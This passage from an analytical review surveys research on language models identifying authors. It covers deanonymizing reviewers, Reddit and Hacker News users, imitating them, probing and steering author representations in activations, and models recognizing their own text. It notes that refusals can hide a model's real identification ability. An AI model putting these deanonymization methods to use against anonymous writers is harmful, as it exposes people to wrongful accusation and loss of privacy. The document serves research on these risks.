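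Recognition also depends on exposure when the writer is an AI. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models which lab's model had written each one. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other labs. It named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It was no better at recognizing Claude's writing than the writing of rival models. It also attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, so this may be the same effect that Ko and colleagues found when ATLAS matched distilled models to their teachers.

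### How far to trust a confident answer

In the Federalist study, the likelihoods favored the right man, but the odds were much too extreme. The Claude models are underconfident instead. Across the public texts, Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17%, and it was right 27% of the time. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time, so its confidence is almost useless.

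Someone who wants to unmask one anonymous writer could therefore ignore Fable 5.2's hesitant answers and act on the rest. But the 87% depends on how many of the writers the model can recognize. In Desai and colleagues' data, about 22% of all answers were above the 25% threshold and right, and about 3% were above it and wrong. Suppose an employer runs the same test on complaints from ordinary staff, who are a tenth as likely to be recognizable, and the rate of confident errors stays the same. Then only about four in ten of the confident answers would be right, and the others could lead to employees being wrongly accused. Nobody has measured whether the error rate does stay the same for such people.

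Repeating the question helps a little in judging an answer, because a name that keeps changing is a good sign that the model can't identify the author. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's overall accuracy stayed between 30% and 31%. It was right all five times for 25% of comments and wrong all five times for 63%. When its answer changed, it usually replaced one wrong name with another.

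### Style, subject or both

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing clipped sentences without subjects and menacing speech without quotation marks. These features are close to what stylometry measures. When it named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and happiness, it cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of one economic puzzle, and British spelling. This identification relied more on deduction from clues, and anyone who knew the field could have done much of it.

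Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's subject helps a model identify who wrote it, using 34 recent language-technology papers that Pangram labeled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. At least one of the two was an author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it.

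Most of the gain comes from the title and abstract, which give a precise research question but fairly little prose. Few other people work on a specialist's narrow problem, so a model can often identify the specialist from the topic without recognizing their style. Style can't explain all of the rise from 53% to 76% either, because the full text also contains the methods, the examples and references to the authors' own earlier work. That rise is also a difference of only eight papers out of 34.

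Identifying who wrote a review depends much less on the subject of the paper under review. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract alone, against 28% from the full review. But a review contains the reviewer's opinions and expertise as well as their prose style, and the test doesn't separate them.

Reviewers can reveal who they are by asking for citations to their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own publications, and for 17% of the rest. Those 106 reviews are 7% of the total but account for roughly a quarter of the model's correct answers. Desai and colleagues could not run this check on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval did not cover it, so an unknown part of the 55% may also come from self-citation.

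Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, papers' titles and abstracts with five possible authors for each. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers on a smaller set. Gloire and Mitra describe the model's result as a nearly fourfold improvement over humans, but random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the human result is oddly poor and the model did about twice as well as chance.

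They also counted how many names it took to cover half of the model's stated probability, and how often the true author was among those names. The last column below shows how often a random set of the same size would include the true author.

| The other four candidates | Names needed | True author among them | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
| Same field, chosen through Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
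| Same field, chosen through OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51.5% | 56% |

The model did no better than chance on this measure when the candidates were those with the most similar work, drawn from OpenAlex, a database of research papers. Gloire and Mitra conclude that a signal of authorship remains even when the candidates are closely matched by topic. But their hardest comparison suggests that an abstract mostly reveals the research area, at least to a model of that generation.

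Rewriting a text changes its style but keeps its content, so it can help show how much the models rely on style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors harder to recognize. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the volunteers' reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Style therefore seems to matter a lot for reviews and very little for papers. However, part of the drop may come from the text looking machine-made, because an AI chose the final wording and the models rarely get the right name for texts that Pangram labels as AI-written. Rewriting gave well-known writers little protection. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward.

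These models evidently use any clue in the text. The mixture formula implies this, since a distinctive opinion can have as high a likelihood ratio as a distinctive use of commas. So when a model names the right author, that is weak evidence that it is especially sensitive to style.

### Do the models' explanations describe how they did it?

Piper found the models' reasons for their correct guesses absurd. Claude's explanation for the unpublished review was that effective altruists, with whom it associated Piper, famously love the film, but Piper doubted that they do. ChatGPT's explanation for the college essay was that it was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper thinks the models pick up imperceptible habits in the prose and then invent a detective story to explain the answer.

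Desai and colleagues reported a more favorable result. From four models' explanations of ICML reviews, they extracted claims that could be checked outside the text, such as a claim about a researcher's publications. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the four models, checked these claims with Google Search and found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 that could be assessed. There was less than one checkable claim for every two explanations, because most of the observations were about the review itself.

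The reason a model gives for naming a writer may be true and still have played no part in its answer. A model might recognize a writer from rhythm and punctuation, then recall accurate facts about that writer and present them as its reasons. To find out whether a reason mattered, a researcher has to change the feature the model cites and see whether the answer changes.

One experiment in the same study did this for a different question, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In texts by people, 9.5% of Opus 5.5's explanations cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated AI writing. Desai and colleagues then took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. This changed at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on who had written the prose, and rerunning the original documents changed just as many, so the dates almost never decided its verdict. But DeepSeek V4.1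 Flash changed its verdict on who had supplied the ideas for 30 of the documents, so the dates did matter for that model.

Nobody has run the equivalent test on names. Desai and colleagues' prompt asks for the explanation before the name, so the explanation could influence the answer, which reasons requested afterward could not do. The explanations are also somewhat useful for spotting wrong answers. Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation for an ICML review discussed technical reasoning or earlier research, and more often wrong when it focused on the review's layout.

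### When a model knows but doesn't answer

Desai and colleagues measured how much refusals can hide this ability by giving Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments in four ways. They either used their detailed prompt or just asked which Reddit user wrote the comment, and they tried each prompt through both the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

| Prompt and route | Comments for which it named someone | Correct names |
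|---|---|---|
| Bare question, Claude Code | 34 | 22 |
| Detailed prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 |
| Bare question, API | 296 | 157 |
| Detailed prompt, API | 480 | 181 |

The same model therefore scored 4% or 36% on the same comments. The sample contains more familiar users than the full set, which raises all four figures. When the model declined through Claude Code, its most common stated reason was the harm of naming the wrong person. It is unclear why the routes differed, since the team had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and switched off its tools.

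Someone who tried only the bare question in Claude Code would conclude that Fable 5.2 can hardly identify anyone. The users who could no longer get their names from Opus 4.8 may have seen something similar. Anthropic might have trained that model to avoid such guesses, or its ability might have weakened, and we can't tell which from the reports. If the model had only refused, that would fit the first explanation, but it also gave wrong names when it did guess. Hu and colleagues found earlier that a chat model's probabilities identified writers far better than its answers did, which shows that a model's answers can understate its ability to identify writers.

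The access route can also make a model seem better at identifying authors than it is. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. One of Piper's readers found that Claude kept guessing writers the reader had listed in the account's preferences. Desai and colleagues therefore ran nearly all of their naming tests through APIs, where the two Claude models refused under 2% of the time.

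### Adding a search engine

A model that can search the web can identify people it did not learn about in training. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than people who try to hide.

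They also built a system for matching large sets of accounts. One model extracts clues from a person's posts, a search step finds the most similar profiles in a database, and a model with more reasoning compares the best candidates and estimates its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older method that did not use language models linked 0.1%. Without the reasoning step, the new system linked only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from comparing a few good candidates carefully.

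The agent in the first experiment worked from a summary of the users' jobs, interests and life histories, without seeing their own prose, and checked these details against public records. It could therefore find a person who had published almost nothing, as long as the facts about that person were online. Together, the two methods threaten privacy more than either does alone.

Of these two abilities, a model that is reading a prompt and continuing it uses only the one that Desai and colleagues measured, which is recognizing a writer without searching. A model that recognizes Oates from a few hundred words does so with the same weights that produce its next word, whereas a search agent finds out about a writer only after it starts looking. Desai and colleagues also tested whether Opus 5.5 could imitate the Reddit users it recognized.

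## Does the inferred author steer what the model writes?

Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and community name. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 and asked who wrote it. The table shows how many accounts Opus 5.5 named for at least one of the two imitations.

| | Accounts it had identified from real comments | Accounts it had failed to identify |
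|---|---|---|
| Username rated familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Username not rated familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 |

The imitations worked mainly for accounts the model could also recognize, so both abilities probably draw on the same stored information. Familiarity with a name alone did little to improve the imitations.

The main weakness of the test is that the same model wrote the comments and judged them. Opus 5.5 might put a user's favorite subject into every imitation and then identify the user by it, even though people who know the user would not be fooled. It might also name a few prolific users whenever it is unsure, which would make imitations of them look better than they are. One way to check is to have the model write comments for the same communities without imitating anyone, then count how often it still names the target user.

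Opus 5.5 also had the username and an instruction to imitate the author. The result shows that a model can write like an author it knows when asked to. It doesn't show whether inferring the author of an unsigned text changes what a model writes.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a model's guess about the author matters comes in three grades. A property of the author, such as skill or nationality, is readable if a probe can recover it from the model's activations. It is steerable if editing the activations that carry it changes the output in the expected way. It is used if the model's estimate of the property affects what it writes when nobody asks about the author or edits the activations.

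A probe may detect information about the writer that has no effect on what the model writes, because researchers train the probe separately and it can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Steering shows that changing the activations changes the output, but it may push them to values that ordinary text never produces. To show that the model uses its own estimate of the writer, researchers would need to remove that estimate and find that the model no longer adjusts to the writer.

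Outputs alone can't show whether a model's inference about the author steers what it writes. Hu and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigned to a review changed with the author of the sample before it, so the model evidently used something in that sample. It may have estimated who was writing, or it may have just responded to the sample's vocabulary.

### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

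In an early experiment that used both a probe and an intervention, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a language model on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and was trained only to predict the next character. It was not given the players' ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating their skill would improve its predictions.

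At each position in the string, each of the model's 16 layers passes on a list of 512 numbers, its activations x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Karvonen used games with known ratings to fit a probe, with weights w and a constant b, that separates weak players of the white pieces from strong ones. Weak players were rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, and strong players above 2050. The probe read activations from turns 25 to 35, because skill is hard to judge from the opening moves.

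The best probe classified 90.5% of players correctly. Even a network that has learned nothing passes on some information about the moves, so Karvonen also trained probes on a copy with random weights. The best of those scored 69.3%. The 21-point difference comes from what the model learned in training. Predicting exact ratings was much harder. The probe missed by 150 points on average, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network, partly because most of the players had similar ratings.

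For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players. The difference between the averages is a "skill vector" v, which can be added to the activations while the model plays:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α makes the model play as if the players were weaker. The model's weights and the list of moves stay the same. Karvonen had each version play 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level and counted a draw as half a win.

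| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In games from the standard starting position, subtracting the vector ruined the model's play and adding it helped only slightly. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the model having little unused ability, because the average game in its training data, at about 1690 Elo, was already better than it could play.

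After 20 random moves the model played much worse, and adding the vector recovered about half of the lost win rate. Because the vector is the same in every position and contains no analysis of the board, the network must already have been able to find better moves. Similarly, the predictor on the invented forum already had the expert's answer but gave it too little weight.

This is strong evidence that skill can be read and steered in this model, but the evidence that the model uses its estimate of skill is weaker. Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players. This fits the idea that random moves lower the model's estimate of the players' skill, and the model then plays worse to match. But random moves also produce positions unlike those in the training games, which could weaken the model's play anyway. The probe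 had also been trained on ordinary games and had to choose between two labels. Karvonen didn't remove the skill estimate to test whether the model's play would stop depending on the quality of the earlier moves.

### Literary style in a prompt

Researchers can detect information about the author of ordinary prose in the activations of quite small models. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) split novels into passages of up to 128 tokens and gave them to a base model with about a billion parameters. They recorded only the activations at the last token of each passage, where the model predicts the next token. With enough text, a linear probe on these activations distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with more than 90% accuracy. The probe did poorly in the earliest layers, where the activations at the last token did not yet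 contain much information from the words before it.

A more complex probe identified which of 13 novels a passage came from with 75% accuracy. It confused books by the same author 7% to 46% of the time, depending on the author, compared with about 2% to 3% for books by different authors. This suggests that the probe didn't rely only on plots and characters' names, since those should make two novels by Woolf about as easy to tell apart as one by Woolf and one by Austen.

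Two other results suggest that "style" here is mostly vocabulary and subject matter. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled every token, destroying the syntax, a probe still distinguished Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy. They also trained a probe to separate Gustave Flaubert from Victor Hugo in French, and it worked about equally well on English translations of the same books. Translation replaces all of an author's words and much of the sentence rhythm but keeps the content, so the probe probably relied on that a good deal.

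*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether probes could separate short German chat messages by students from AI imitations, using six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Given one message of each kind, a typical probe scored the AI message as more AI-like about 83% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs managed about 89%, so a probe's success does not mean that the model did anything sophisticated to detect authorship. The study had no intervention, so its results are evidence only that authorship can be read from the models' activations. They do not show whether it affects what the models write.

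Laubrock also found that a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in the wrong order more often than the right one. The features that marked a newspaper article as AI-written evidently indicated human authorship in casual messages. A probe for "the author is an AI" may therefore be detecting a particular kind of formal vocabulary instead.

### Steering a model toward a person or a persona

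Researchers have since steered models toward individual writers in ordinary language, where success is harder to measure than in chess. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) took a sample of a person's posts and had a small chat model paraphrase it, reversing one aspect of the style at a time. The main experiments used tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. They subtracted the activations for the paraphrases from those for the original sample to get a direction for each aspect, then added a weighted combination of these directions to the model's activations while it rewrote someone else's text.

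With the better of two models, the rewritten texts scored closer to the target author's style on a standard measure than texts from two earlier steering methods, and they shared little wording with the sample. Telling the model to imitate the sample also produced high style scores, but Tran and colleagues discounted them because the model had copied the sample's phrases. High style scores alone are therefore not good evidence that a model has grasped an author's style.

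These results show that a model can be steered toward a person's writing style. Because the task was to keep the original meaning, they can't show whether this also brings in the person's opinions or knowledge.

Making a model's internal representations resemble those of a model playing a persona doesn't always make it write like that persona. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* by editing the K/V cache, which stores the results of earlier computation that a model uses to produce each new word. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer as a terse emergency nurse, but replaced parts of its cache with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. They then counted words typical of the graduate, such as "um" and "bootcamp".

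Replacing the values in the early layers made them closely resemble the graduate's, but the model used none of the graduate's typical words. Replacing the values in the middle layers produced a nearly identical resemblance and about 15 such words per 100. Replacing those in the late layers produced about 10 per 100, in very repetitive text. The results come from one pair of personas and ten short replies per condition, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere. The inserted values also contained some information about what the graduate had already said in the other run, so the experiment transferred more than a persona. Even so, the early-layer result shows that a model's internal values can closely resemble a persona's without changing what the model writes.

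The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a direction that pushed a model's answers about chakras one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation on the subject. Steering that works on short prompts is therefore only weak evidence that the same direction will have the same effect later in a chat.

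### Information that barely reaches the output

A model can also contain accurate information about a person and hardly use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, told Mistral-7B which demographic group a survey respondent belonged to, covering 169 groups such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani then compared the distances between the groups in the model's activations with how differently the groups had answered Pew Research Center surveys. In one part of the network, the two measures correlated at up to about 0.6, so groups with similar opinions tended to lie close together.

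A probe's predictions from a single component of the network were 21% to 31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers were. But replacing the respondent's entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani also copied activations between prompts about different groups. The effect on the answers was clearest for a set of groups whose arrangement inside the model was among the least accurate.

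The prompt in this experiment stated the identity, so the model did not have to infer the persona. That makes the result more striking, because the prompt left no uncertainty about who was supposed to be answering. The experiment also covered only one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of output, survey answers.

Laubrock's models had a similar problem. The probes separated the students' messages from the AI ones, but when Laubrock asked the models directly, several tended to rate the students' messages as more likely to be AI-written. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B rated the AI message as more likely to be AI-written only about 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average across the six families, though not in every case. In another experiment, including about 2,000 labeled news articles in the fine-tuning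 data improved one model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages. A small set of examples can therefore change which features a model uses as evidence of authorship, without adding much to what a probe can read.

### How models judge whether they wrote a text

Researchers have traced one authorship judgment, whether a model wrote a given text itself, unusually far inside the model. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed Llama3-8B-Instruct one text at a time, written either by the model or by a person. It told the two apart with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets, beating chance on three. The base version stayed near 50% on all four, which suggests that a model learns to recognize its own writing in post-training.

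To find out what the judgment depends on, they took 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a person. They averaged the difference in activations between the two texts to get a direction. Adding this direction at about the middle of the network made the model claim it had written any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text, including its own. When asked who wrote a newspaper passage about election lawsuits, the model with the direction added answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

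In a test they called "coloring", Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only to the words of the text, not to the position where the model answers. The model was then more likely to claim it had written the text. Coloring also worked when the model had to choose which of two texts it had written. It therefore affects how the model processes the text as well as its tendency to answer "me".

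They also removed the direction entirely. Claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, while answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Of the authorship experiments described so far, this comes closest to testing whether the model uses the direction, because it removes something the model normally relies on. But it only shows an effect on answers to a direct question about authorship. The texts that matched the direction best were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical. The model may therefore be checking whether a text sounds like a chatbot, which is a reasonable way to answer but doesn't identify a particular writer.

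The base model's activations also matched the direction more closely for text that the model had written. The strength of the match correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and weakly (0.15 or less). So the base model's activations contained the information, but the model apparently didn't use it to answer the question.

### Comparing a text with the Assistant's predictions

G. put the same question to a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in the experiment with the librarian, the pirate and the dragon. The 22 personas and the default Assistant each judged 30 one-sentence summaries by every persona. Each entry in the resulting 23-by-22 matrix is the average probability that an evaluator answered "Me" to one writer's summaries. Personas answered "Me" to their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78.

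When the evaluator was the Assistant, it tended to be less likely to claim a persona's text the further that persona was from the Assistant in the model's activations (a correlation of −0.88 across the 22 writers). Claims also fell as the entropy gap grew. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and the gap is the entropy when the Assistant reads a persona's text minus the entropy when the persona reads it. The gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the probability of claiming the text and +0.66 with distance.

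This rule failed when a distinctive persona was the evaluator. The pirate's claims, for example, did not depend much on whether the real writer would have found the text easier to predict. They depended more on whether the pirate was more certain about it than the Assistant. G.'s likelihood-ratio interpretation is therefore that the model computes something like

P(text | current persona) / P(text | Assistant)

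G. suggests that the model always compares the current persona with the Assistant because it builds each persona as a departure from the Assistant. A model prompted with "You are a pirate" can therefore compare the pirate with the Assistant, but it can't easily access what it would predict as another persona, such as a dragon.

G. tried 22 substitutes for the Assistant to check whether any persona could serve as the comparison. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators. But it ranked between 15th and 22nd for evaluators that resembled it, so the likelihood-ratio reading explains only part of the matrix. A rule fitted to the other evaluators predicted a new evaluator's claims with a correlation of 0.47, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

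G. also steered the model along a direction related to entropy, and the probability that it claimed to have written a summary ranged from 0.99 to 0.05, regardless of who had written it. This shows that the direction can control the answer. But most of the effect came from editing the tokens before the summary. Editing only the summary's tokens made the model less likely to claim its own texts, whichever way G. steered. A likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible authors explain the summary, should depend heavily on those tokens, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the model computes one. G. considers the result compatible with a likelihood ratio, because the direction mostly reflects a running average of uncertainty over the preceding text, and a likelihood-ratio test would also have to add up evidence as the model reads.

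The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model recognizes its own writing by how predictable it finds the text. Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no relation between predictability and the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. G. found a strong relation across personas in the 70-billion-parameter model, but that model almost never claimed to have written famous passages, which it could predict very easily. Both results rule out the simplest explanation, that a model claims any text it could have predicted.

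Models can also fail to recognize their own disguised writing. In Laubrock's pilot tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged German messages that they had written to sound like students in a group chat. With each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14%.

### Recognition without a question

A model may respond to its own writing even when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions, written by themselves and by one another. Every model was most certain about what came next, measured as lowest entropy, when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no difference. In OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared when developers trained the model to imitate example dialogues.

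This is the best evidence here of unprompted use, because the author of the earlier text affects the predictions the model writes from. But at least part of the effect could occur without the model representing that it wrote the text. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming word is, and changing this signal changes the entropy of the output. A model's own text is mostly predictable to it, so the signal stays low and the predictions stay confident. When G. and Lindsey asked models directly whether someone else had written the start of their reply, the models could often tell, but they used a different mechanism to answer.

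A related experiment by G. shows predictions changing as evidence about a character builds up. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read the answers under a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 or so tokens, its surprise was two to three times as high as under the right persona prompt. By about the 80th token, much of that gap had closed. The mixture formula predicts this pattern if the posterior moves from the Assistant to the pirate. But a model that simply gave pirate vocabulary a higher probability after a lot of it had appeared would produce the same pattern.

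### Does the model represent an author or copy patterns?

On this rival explanation, a model continues whatever patterns it has seen. It follows short sentences with short sentences, British spelling with British spelling, and weak chess moves with weak moves. Continuing these patterns improves its predictions without requiring it to estimate who is writing. The counting rule in Cagnetta and Christensen's toy world works like this, and Laubrock's study, where word counts succeeded, shows how much information about the writer a text's surface features contain.

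The evidence favors stored, reusable bundles of traits over mere copying from the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model connects those traits to a person. Opus 5.5 had no comments to copy when it imitated Reddit users from their names, so it must have stored something about them. In Karvonen's model, a single vector changed the quality of play across thousands of different games. But a username could simply retrieve a list of favorite phrases, and the chess vector could represent "good moves come next" without referring to a player.

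To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a trait that belongs to the author but has never appeared alongside the author's style. Suppose researchers invent a writer called Hale, who uses long sentences and many semicolons, and train a model on essays with Hale's byline. They also train it on plain reports by other people that mention Hale's belief that a certain bridge opened in 1911, although every other source gives 1912. Hale's essays never mention the bridge. The researchers then give the model an unsigned passage in Hale's style that stops just before the bridge's opening date.

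If the model only copies patterns, it should write 1912, because it has never seen Hale's style together with 1911. If it infers Hale from the style and applies what it knows about Hale, it should write 1911 more often than it does after a passage in another invented writer's style. In that case, removing the internal direction for Hale should make the model write 1912 again, even if it keeps using semicolons.

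None of the studies described here ran this experiment. A positive result would be more informative than a negative one, because a model might recognize Hale and still fail to combine two facts it learned from separate documents. The result could also depend on how the researchers introduce Hale, since a name at the top of a page may lead the model to use the belief when the style alone does not.

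## How do bylines and source labels change a model's treatment of a text?

A model that reads a byline has less to infer about the author from the style. Many web pages carry the writer's name, the site's name or both, and a model can learn what kind of text tends to follow each name. Such labels can change what a model learns from the labeled text during training. In a prompt, they can change what the model writes next, or how it rates a passage whose wording stays the same.

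### A model that always has a label

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on 140 gigabytes of text, putting a "control code" before every passage to name its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. When they gave the model the code Horror and the opening "A knife", it continued with a scream and a spider. With the same opening but the code Reviews, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave it a rating of 4.0.

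Web addresses also worked as codes, including invented ones. Keskar and colleagues made up an address for a CNN article about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

CTRL learned the probability of a text given its source. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each source given a text:

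P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source)

Keskar and colleagues scored a text under each source label and ranked the labels by the result. Reddit's legal advice forum came first for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", and Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, came first for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet. People can therefore use the same learned associations to steer the model toward a source and to work out where a text probably came from.

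Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior, P(source), because the real proportions of the training data favored the largest sources too heavily. Suppose a sentence is 30 times as probable after the legal forum's code as after Wikipedia's. With equal priors, the forum is 30 times as likely as Wikipedia to be the source. If the training data has 100 times as much Wikipedia text as forum text and the prior reflects this, Wikipedia is about 3.3 times as likely as the forum.

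A small change to the text can change the rankings. The top-ranked source for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a period, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't. Keskar and colleagues also warn that the rankings don't measure truth, since a claim and its denial both appear wherever people argue about it.

### Web addresses in pre-training

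CTRL requires a code every time, which is inconvenient in a general-purpose model. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. The same model trained without domains averaged 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

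The final phase is essential because a model that saw addresses throughout its training came to depend on them. It averaged only 50.3% when Gao and colleagues tested it without them.

Replacing each address with a random string worked as well as using the real one. The benefit during training therefore comes from labels that show which documents belong together, and the model doesn't need a name it can interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are worth more attention, or may organize what it learns better, but they did not test which of these happens.

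A web address can also affect the finished model's answers. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and put it before the prompt. This raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the model trained without them gained 0.1 points. Each test had at most 1,000 questions, so the half-point gain could be partly luck.

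Real addresses had larger effects in a harder version of the tests, without worked examples in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. (The introduction to the study credits a gain of about six points to the invented quiz site, but the table of results lists it under Fact Monster.)

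The network's weights were the same in all three cases, so the address changed how the model used what it had learned. The mixture formula predicts this if the address gives more weight to writers who get such questions right. But a trivia site also consists of short questions with short answers, so its address may have indicated the format. The small loss with 4chan's address fits this second explanation, because a label for unreliable writers should have caused a larger loss if reliability were the main factor.

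### How labels can weaken inference

If a label usually gives the source of a text, a model gains less in training from learning to infer it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. Each grammar combined five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gives 32 grammars. In half of the training strings, labels at the start revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The other half never had labels.

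Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the start of an unlabeled string and checked how often it completed the string grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

Models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. Likewise, probes of these models' internal states could recover the grammar no better than chance after five symbols, but most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols. On longer prompts, the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the model trained with none.

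The explanation that Higuchi and colleagues offer is the mixture formula with a label in place of the author:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σⱼ P(continuation | prompt, label j) × P(label j | prompt)

Labeled strings make the first factor easier to learn, because the model practices writing in a grammar it has been given. They give it no practice at the second factor, guessing the label. The label is easy to guess from a long prompt but not from a short one, so the improvement in the first factor can help more when the prompt is long.

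One of Higuchi and colleagues' own results fits this account poorly. Their models predicted the next symbol equally well whatever labels they had seen in training, at every position checked, including the sixth. A model that could not infer the grammar from five symbols should predict what follows a little worse. Perhaps the deficit is tiny for each symbol but adds up over a completion, because every symbol in it has to be right.

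Higuchi and colleagues' grammars are far simpler than human styles, and real web text mixes pages with and without bylines. Their result still suggests that a model could respond strongly to a byline but be poor at inferring the same author from a user's first sentence.

### Learning which sources to trust

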